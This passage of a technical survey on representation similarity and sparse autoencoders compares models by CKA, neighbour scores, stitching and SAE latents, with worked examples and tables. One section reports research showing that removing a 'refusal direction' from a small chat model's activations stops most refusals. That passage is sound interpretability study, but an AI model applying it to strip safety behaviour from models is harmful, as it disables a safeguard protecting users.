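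Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. Let X be a matrix with one row per text and one column per coordinate of the layer, with each column's average subtracted, and let Y be the same for the other model. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one representation is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The directions that vary most dominate the score, so a weak feature hardly counts.

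The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which texts each model places close together. Let N₁(i) be the k texts whose activations are closest to those of text i in one model, and N₂(i) the k closest in the other. The score is the average over all texts of

|N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

This ignores how far apart the neighbours are and in which direction they lie.

In stitching, researchers fit a map from a layer of one model to a layer of another, insert the mapped activations, and let the receiving model compute the rest. Only this method tests whether the receiving model can use what the other represents. But a flexible map may do some of the computation, and a model can use information from another even if the two divide it into different features.

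A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose the original model has one neuron that activates at 2 for French text and 0 for English, and another that activates at 1 for a question and 0 for a statement. We compare it with three other models on four texts, a statement and a question in each language. The rotated model has the same activations, rotated by 45 degrees. The reweighted model has the same two neurons, but they activate at 1 for French and 2 for questions. The French-only model has no neuron for questions.

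| Compared with the original | Rotated | Reweighted | French-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for the "French" neuron | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Best match for the "question" neuron | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Nearest neighbours shared (k = 1) | all | none | all |
| Linear map back to the original | exact | exact | recovers only "French" |

With their averages subtracted, the original model's neurons (the columns of X) take the values ±1 and ±0.5, and the reweighted model's (the columns of Y) take ±0.5 and ±1. XᵀX then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 1 and 4, and YᵀX has 2 and 2, so the CKA between the two models is (4 + 4)/(√17 × √17) = 8/17. A French question's nearest neighbour also changes, from a French statement in the original model to an English question in the reweighted one.

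The reweighted model has exactly the same features as the original, while the French-only model lacks one of them. Yet the French-only model is much more similar to the original by both CKA and the neighbour score. Agreement in overall geometry therefore isn't a reliable test of whether two models have the same features.

### Neurons and axes

In the best-known comparison of single neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They chose such similar models because larger differences should make agreement less likely. For each neuron in one model, they computed the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens of the Pile. From each result, they subtracted the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They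 called the neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 (1.27 per cent) were universal, compared with 4.16 per cent in a small GPT-2 and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold for counting a neuron as universal is arbitrary, but a neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in all the others.

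Most of the universal neurons had clear meanings. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron devoted to one feature. The activations of the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that each mixes many features. The experiment therefore shows that some individual features recur across seeds. The other 95 to 99 per cent of neurons could also carry the same features in each model, but in different mixtures.

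In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues asked whether the coordinates of a model's hidden states also recur in other models. They ran 627 sentences through 12 models from six families. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's hidden states.

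The average correlation was 0.27 before the rotation and 0.25 after it, and it fell in all 12 pairs. Two Pythia-160M models with different seeds had a higher correlation, 0.30, but the rotation lowered it by about as much. Rotation would make no difference if the coordinates were arbitrary, so the drop implies that they are not. De Varda and colleagues call the axes partially canonical, rather than the best possible, because they also found rotations that improved on them.

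Rotation preserves every distance between sentences, so the 0.25 that remains comes from the overall geometry. Only the difference of about 0.02 is evidence about the axes, and an axis may still mix several features. The researchers also matched the coordinates to brain recordings of people reading the same sentences. Rotation lowered the correlations from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The effect is small but interesting because a brain shares neither a transformer's architecture nor its training algorithm.

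### Matching latents across models

SAEs let researchers compare individual features that no single neuron represents. Wang, Ge and colleagues used them in *Towards Universality* (2024) to compare transformers with Mamba, an architecture that passes information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. Most of the features they found were similar in the two architectures, and the circuits they examined in Mamba resembled those of transformers, with some differences. Lan and colleagues also used SAEs to compare the feature spaces of different language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

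To interpret a match rate between models, we need to know how often latents match between SAEs trained on the same model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of their latents. It counted two latents as a match if they were each other's nearest neighbours and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Peng and colleagues, using a different matching rule on an embedding model, found matches for 91.8 per cent of latents in an SAE with 512 latents, 87.0 per cent with 4,096 and 54.5 per cent with 32,768. A match rate of 50 per cent between two models could therefore be nearly as high as the method allows, or it could indicate a real difference between the models.

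The rate can also understate agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs can cover the same region of activation space with different latents, so two models could represent the same few-dimensional structure even if none of the latents for it matched.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* avoids the matching step by training one SAE on several vision models together. The SAE takes activations from any one model and is trained to reconstruct those of all the others. Its latents are shared by construction, and the shared concepts it found range from low-level features to higher-level ones. But the loss favors latents that help reconstruct every model's activations, so features peculiar to one model are unlikely to enter the dictionary. The method is therefore useful for describing what models share, but not for measuring how much of each model is shared.

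### Agreement in predictions

Under the identifiability theorem, models with equal predictions have linearly related last layers, so it matters how far models with different seeds agree in their predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence on 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

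At the start of training, all the models assign nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. Between about steps 16 and 256, their predictions become much more alike, because every model learns how common each token is. The predictions then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as the models begin to use context. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly converge again, while those of the smallest models end training about as far apart as they started.

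The models' loss fell throughout, even while their predictions diverged, so each was getting closer to the true distribution but making different errors. The models agreed closely around step 256, when their predictions reflected little more than word frequencies. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the structure of the text.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the models' predictions agreed much more on common tokens and function words, such as "the", than on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models' predictions differed more than the untrained models' had. The theorem's condition therefore fails most clearly for rare words, which have the fewest examples in the training data. These results are about outputs, so they do not show that the models' features differ.

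### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when their architectures, objectives and types of training data differ. Huh's team ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models. More capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models.

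The hypothesis goes further than the view that features come from the training data. A model trained only on text and one trained only on images have no training data in common, so whatever they share would have to come from the world that both kinds of data describe.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger models can score higher by chance. For unrelated random representations with n samples and d dimensions, CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider models look more alike. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in this experiment, whatever the width. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers and deeper models have more pairs.

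To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer belonged to the images, and computed the best score each time. They took as the threshold t the value that only 5 per cent of such scores exceed, and replaced the original score s with

(s − t) / (1 − t)

or with zero if s was below t. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which models converge only in which inputs they place near one another.

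Even this agreement may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a larger collection, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, and the share of common neighbours among the ten nearest dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. The share held up only when they increased the number of neighbours compared in proportion to the collection. They conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

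*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models also extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, the researchers linked the samples into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects every sample. The trees of more capable models had more links in common. But when the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths in both models, the trend with capability flattened.

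*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies to all three studies. A minimum spanning tree always links each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the vision and language models shared. Agreement between the trees is therefore mostly the same evidence as agreement between nearest neighbours.

Shi and colleagues object that the recalibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3, and a large one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the large model now appears less similar. The threshold for CKA is highest in layers whose activations vary in many directions, which may not be the layers that produced the best score. Among the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi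 and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its direction in all four model families they tested. They therefore regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

They also repeated the enlargement experiment with collections of 256 to 16,384 images. For pairs of vision and language models, the typical neighbour score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for pairs of Pythia-410M models with different seeds. This last result matters most for the retraining question, because it shows that models with the same training data and architecture agree even on fine distinctions between inputs. Models that share neither agree mainly on coarse ones.

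None of these tests identifies individual features. The French-only model in the example has all the same nearest neighbours as the original but still lacks a feature, so even perfect agreement on neighbours would not fully settle whether retraining produces the same features.

### Agreement without training

Shuffling the inputs shows how similar two models would look if their representations were unrelated, but not how similar they would look if they had learned nothing. To test this, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families with randomly initialised versions of them on 800 reasoning problems. The untrained models were more similar to one another than the trained ones were, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612, and they shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435).

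Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar. Some of the similarity may also come from the choice of problems, which were taken from four collections that differ in format, length and vocabulary. An untrained network's activations reflect many of these differences, so all the untrained models could group the problems in the same way. Such groupings would be dataset features. Shuffling the problems would not reveal them, because it removes all agreement between the models, including any that comes from the groupings.

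*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that found an even larger difference in CKA. Between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.8 without training and 0.01 after it. But the neighbour score rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. The paper attributes the trained models' low CKA to a few coordinates with extremely large values, which dominate the formula. If that is right, the low CKA is weak evidence about the features in the remaining coordinates.

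The two experiments used different models and texts, so we can't tell why their neighbour scores disagree. Together, the experiments show that a CKA of 0.6 between trained models is weak evidence that the models learned the same things. This result concerns overall geometry, so it isn't evidence against the finding that some individual neurons and latents recur across models.

How much two trained models agree also depends on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. This fits the idea that models encode their inputs in similar ways and then process them differently. It doesn't contradict the identifiability theorem, which predicts that models with the same predictions match most closely in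 their last layers. These models made different predictions, and the theorem allows linear maps that would lower CKA.

Another experiment tested whether models use what they share. A classifier trained on one model's activations was right 66 per cent of the time about whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5 per cent of answers on the few problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5 per cent on the 224 problems that at least 10 of them solved. Since the classifier did little better than guessing, it may have found only a small part of the information about correctness, and the models may use the rest.

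Stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representations. Earlier work cited by Gurnee and colleagues used a linear map to join separately trained networks, with little loss in performance. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small nonlinear networks to translate hidden states between Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. When compared with 20 questions, each translated state was closest to the right one 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance.

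Inserting the translated states into the receiving model while it generated text had much less effect. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a wrong question. In the two pairs where Mistral-7B was the receiving model, the text was never closest to the right question. The receiving model may therefore be unable to use a translated state even when a researcher can identify the question from it, although a poor translation could also explain the failure.

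### An account based on shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues describe representations as sums of attribute directions plus noise, and use this to explain why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, two inputs that share many attributes will be close together in every model. Their exact distance depends on the strengths of the attributes, which vary between models.

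The argument holds only if the strengths stay within limits. In the reweighted model above, every text has the same attributes as in the original, but the changed strengths give each text a different nearest neighbour.

To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 30 representations of captioned images, taken from text, vision and combined models. Neighbours based on the latents usually agreed better across models than those based on the raw activations, especially between text and images. They also paired the latents of different models one to one. The correlations between the paired latents' activations were thousands of standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the images.

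Unlike most tests of the Platonic hypothesis, this one provides evidence about individual features. The difference of thousands of standard deviations rules out chance, but it doesn't show that most latents match, because even a weak correlation can be highly significant in a large sample. The SAEs also all learned from the same images and captions, so some matches could reflect regularities in that data that would appear with any network. Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights is some evidence against this, since few latents recurred even between SAEs trained on that same network.

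On this account, the agreement between models also depends on the data used to compare them. Models can agree only on attributes that vary in those texts or images. A collection with many animals and vehicles will show agreement about them, but it can't show whether the models have the same features for legal reasoning. Comparisons on inputs unlike anything in the training data would probably show little agreement.

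### Data, architecture and training method

Agreement between models has several possible causes, and most comparisons don't narrow them to one. Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 models had the same training data, architecture and training method, so any of these could have produced the universal neurons. The comparison of transformers with Mamba makes architecture a less likely cause of the matching features, although both architectures process text token by token and are trained by gradient descent. Comparisons of language models with vision models vary the training data most, but the similarities are coarse.

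Bangachev and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes statistically, using all 435 pairs of their 30 representations. Agreement was higher when the model with less training data was trained on more text or images, and when both models were trained on text. It was lower when one model was trained on text and the other on images. This supports a role for the training data, but newer models tend to be larger and trained on more data, so a regression on existing models can separate these factors only roughly.

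The strongest evidence that data alone do not determine a model's features comes from Shi and colleagues' analysis of a linear autoencoder, a network simple enough to analyse completely. It compresses an input x with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W, so its output is WEx. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. The data determine the best output, so they determine the compressed representation Ex only up to the choice of V.

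When Shi and colleagues trained pairs of such networks by plain gradient descent, the random starting weights determined V. None of the 48 pairs at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data, met their criteria for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, the pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more examples.

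Once there was enough data, networks trained from different seeds kept the same subspace of information under every training method. So in this network, the data determine what the representation contains, and the training method determines whether different seeds arrange it in the same way. An SAE would be sensitive to the arrangement because V can stretch some directions more than others.

Larger networks follow this pattern only in part. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images and compared a small layer just before the output. All 96 pairs trained with weight decay agreed on both neighbours and distances. All 96 trained without it also agreed on neighbours, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but some differences in distances remained. The GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared were also trained with weight decay, so some of the agreement between their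 seeds may come from the training method as well as from the text.

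## Whether the tools read the network or the text

When two models yield matching latents, the match may come from the text that researchers ran through both. Text could also produce latents in a single model, as with Heimersheim's imagined Wikipedia latents, which exist only because Wikipedia pages resemble one another. To find out how much of an SAE's dictionary comes from the text, researchers can run the same text through an untrained network, or different text through the trained one.

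### SAEs on untrained networks

If latents describe what a network has learned, an SAE should find little to describe in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at various depths, using 100 million tokens of web text, and compared five versions of each model.

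| Version | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | trained |
| Step 0 | starting weights, before any training | starting values |
| Noise control | trained | new random noise at every token |

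In the noise control, a token such as "the" starts from a new random vector each time it occurs, so the activations carry no information about the words. In every other version, a token always starts from the same vector.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE using an automated procedure called fuzzing. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. It then reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

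For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while those of the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap was narrower in larger models. On measures of reconstruction, too, the random versions were generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens or varying the size of the dictionary changed the results little. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

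Heap and colleagues did find one measure on which trained models differ. For each latent, they took the passages that activate it most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A latent that responds only to the word "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. It tended to be lower in the random versions, whose latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

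Entropy alone doesn't measure how abstract a latent is, because the noise control had consistently high entropy too. Its latents responded to many different tokens because they were unrelated to the tokens. In the later layers of a trained model, by contrast, latents respond to many tokens but a language model can still explain them.

### Why random weights give readable latents

One hypothesis is that the input is already a sparse mixture of features and that a random network preserves it. Suppose the input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

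Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, and only the directions change, from the columns of D to those of WD. An SAE could therefore find the same features before and after the random layer. A nonlinear layer distorts this structure but doesn't necessarily destroy it. When Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a small random ReLU network, the features still formed separate arms in the output.

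A transformer's residual stream also keeps each token's starting vector, even if the layers add only noise, so an SAE can learn a separate latent for each common token. This would explain why the random versions have so many single-token latents, and why readable latents disappear when tokens no longer have consistent starting vectors.

The other hypothesis is that random networks create sparse structure. To test it, Heap and colleagues compared artificial data made from sparse features with random noise of the same mean and variance. At the same quality of reconstruction, SAEs gave a much sparser description of the artificial data than of the noise. After both had passed through a random network, the difference nearly vanished, which suggests that the network's outputs look fairly sparse whatever the input. SAEs also compressed real word vectors better after the vectors had passed through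 a random network than before. The researchers found some support for both hypotheses and did not decide between them.

The first hypothesis implies that the readable latents of an untrained network are dataset features, while the second implies that some of them come from the architecture. Heap and colleagues add that an untrained network does perform a simple computation, passing on or sharpening the structure of its input. They note that an SAE may be describing this computation correctly, even though the network didn't learn it from text.

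### Where training makes a difference

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer transformer by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does alone.

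This agrees with Heap and colleagues' results for small models. The methods of judging latents also differed. Bricken and colleagues looked for interesting interpretations and were unimpressed by single-token latents, whereas fuzzing gives such latents high scores because they are easy to explain.

A latent can also describe both the text and the network. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to single digits in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, merges neighbouring digits, so a one-digit token in base64 is never followed by another digit. The network uses this regularity of the tokenised text. The latent raises the scores of much the same tokens as a related latent for letters in base64, but it raises the scores of digits far less. The SAE had no information about the output, so the match between the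 latent's effect on the output and the pattern in the text is evidence about the network.

Board games provide the clearest evidence that training matters. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The training data listed only the moves, not the board positions. The researchers listed facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and checked whether the latents tracked them.

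One of their measures, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each fact and averages the results. It rates detection by the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the latent's activations on which the fact is true, and R is the share of positions with that fact on which the latent is active. A latent with P = 0.9 and R = 0.8 scores 0.85. The other measure, board reconstruction, uses only latents that are right at least 95 per cent of the time, and scores how well they recover the whole board in new games.

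| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained on labelled boards | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks' coverage is above zero partly because a latent can get a positive F1 without tracking the fact it is scored on. For a fact that holds in a tenth of positions, a latent that was always active would have a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Good reconstruction is harder to achieve by chance, and the random networks scored almost zero on it. The SAEs on the trained networks also missed much of the information, since the classifiers show that nearly all of it was present.

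Heap and colleagues suggest that the contrast with their own results comes from the data. Concepts in language are usually rare, so they are already sparse in the input, but a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. The choice of measure probably matters at least as much. To track whether a knight is still on f3, a network has to follow the moves, and a random network hasn't learned to do this. Karvonen and colleagues found that even on trained networks, many latents responded only to surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens. Their measures don't count such latents, whereas fuzzing gives them credit.

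This explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 with random weights, whose latents were often easy to describe but seldom recurred between seeds. Training the network therefore affects whether latents recur and whether they track something the network has to compute, but has much less effect on how easy they are to explain.

### Random directions in a trained network

Another control keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random. If an SAE succeeds by learning the right directions, one that can't learn them should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The first has a frozen decoder, which keeps its random starting directions. The second has a soft-frozen decoder, which can adjust each direction but must keep its cosine similarity with the starting direction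 at 0.8 or higher. The third has a frozen encoder with random weights, and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers measured interpretability by how often GPT-4o-mini, given a description of a latent, correctly predicted whether a passage activated it. The best restricted SAE scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. For probing, they picked the single latent that best separated two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and used it as a classifier. In the editing test, they replaced some of the latents' values on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

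| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match ordinary ones, but no restricted SAE in the table does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close in probing and falls well behind in editing, while the soft-frozen one does the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. Most of the differences are real, but many are small, and a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random dictionary would score.

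The editing score is especially hard to interpret. It averages success in changing the target fact with success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE on the same layer.

A rough calculation shows why random directions can reconstruct so much. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02. But the SAE has 73,728 directions, and the 160 closest to a given activation have an average similarity to it of about 0.066. Each of them accounts for 0.066², or about 0.0044, of the activation's squared length. If they were at right angles to one another, the 160 together would account for 0.70 of it. Because they all point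 partly towards the activation, they overlap, which reduces the share to about 0.70/1.70 = 0.41. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.43 for directions drawn uniformly at random. The 0.57 in the table is for random directions drawn to match the spread of the real activations.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because its directions can still move partway towards a feature. The researchers calculate that these directions have almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit. Suppose r is a starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, as almost any feature nearly is in so many dimensions. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the possible similarity falls to 0.31, and the editing score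 fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

Both decoder restrictions also leave the encoder free to learn. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and interpretability and probing depend only on that. Freezing the encoder is therefore a stricter test for these two measures. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered only three features, although it explained about two thirds of the variation. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the three other types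 of SAE recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its restricted versions again came close to the ordinary version. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and say explicitly that they do not reject SAEs themselves.

### Changing the text and keeping the network

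If SAEs mainly find the most common features, changing the analysis data should change which features they find. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* with a feature that affects a model's safety. Chat models refuse many harmful requests. Earlier research had compared harmful with harmless instructions to find a contrastive direction that controls this behaviour. Removing that direction from the activations stops most refusals.

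Kissane and colleagues computed this direction for a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, from 64 pairs of instructions. They then trained two SAEs on the same layer of the model, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. They trained one on the Pile, which is mostly web text, books and papers, and the other on conversations with chatbots. Both datasets had the model's chat formatting, so the formatting can't explain the results.

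The SAE trained on chat reconstructed the refusal direction much better than the one trained on the Pile. A single latent from the chat SAE approximated the direction at least as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The chat latent responded to the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest latent in the Pile SAE responded to mentions of harm in general, such as "bomb" or "terrorists". Removing the chat latent's direction from the model prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

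The problem barely showed up in standard measures. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 81 per cent for the chat SAE. This 6-point gap doesn't show that the features the Pile SAE missed include one important for safety.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to be worth a latent. A dictionary of 32,768 latents can't include everything, so it omits whatever lowers the SAE's average loss least. A latent lowers that loss by roughly its benefit when active multiplied by how often it is active. If harmful requests were a thousand times as common in chat as in web text, a latent for them would lower the average loss about a thousand times as much in an SAE trained on chat as in one trained on web text.

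Both SAEs were trained on the same model, so the model had the feature all along and the SAE trained on the Pile failed to find it. Heimersheim was willing to accept this kind of error. Another result is closer to the kind he objected to. The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model that Qwen's developers had used to make the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

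Kissane and colleagues infer that the choice of text matters more for this task than the choice between the two models. One explanation is that the base model already uses a feature for harmful requests, and later training linked that feature to refusal. Another is that harmful requests resemble one another and so form a cluster in the activations, whether or not the base model uses it. If the second explanation is right, the same latent would be a dataset feature of the base model and a model feature of the chat model. The SAE alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because it is trained only on activations.

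The study covers one small model, and the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text. Since SAEs also differ between seeds, chance could explain some of the gap, although it appeared in several tests. Comparisons on GPT-2 small suggest that the text matters more than the seed. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 6 to 29 per cent of their latents, while SAEs that differed only in seed shared about 55 per cent or more.

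### A fixed set of features behind different dictionaries

Peng and colleagues explain these results by proposing that every SAE samples from the same set of atomic features and that the text determines which of them it finds. On this account there is a fixed set of features to find, though the results might suggest otherwise. They postulate that every activation is a sum of at most K out of M atomic features. The strengths of the features are never negative, and their directions are distinct enough that two different lists of K strengths never produce the same activation.

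If all combinations of features occur, the uniqueness theorem rules out any other equally economical dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly. A smaller dictionary that reproduces them exactly must use at least 2K entries on some texts. Peng and colleagues prove this second claim by linking each atomic direction to the entries that rebuild it in the other dictionary. They show that if that dictionary always uses fewer than 2K entries, every group of atomic directions is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. By Hall's theorem, each atomic direction can then be paired with a different entry, so the other dictionary has at least M entries and is not smaller.

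Real SAEs have too few latents for all the atomic features and see only some of the possible texts. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of the analysis data in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature is thus safe if it is common enough compared with everything that the dictionary has to leave out.

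As an illustration, suppose that there are six atomic features, that every text has exactly two of them, and that C is 1.5.

| Feature | Share of web texts | Share of chats |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| News | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Question | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Law | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Request for advice | 0.049 | 0.40 |
| Harmful request | 0.001 | 0.10 |

With three latents, T(3) is 0.20 for both texts, so an SAE recovers features with a share of at least 0.30. The web SAE finds "English", "news" and "question", and the chat SAE finds "English", "question" and "request for advice". They share two of their three latents, although the model is the same. With five latents, the web SAE misses only harmful requests, and the chat SAE misses only law. With six, both find all the features. The theory explains the refusal experiment with a fixed set of features, and it predicts that larger dictionaries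 would fix the omission.

The guarantee can be weak. If the i-th most common feature has a share proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for a number of features proportional to √m. A dictionary 100 times as large is then guaranteed to recover only ten times as many features. Peng and colleagues' simulated SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so a stronger theorem may be possible.

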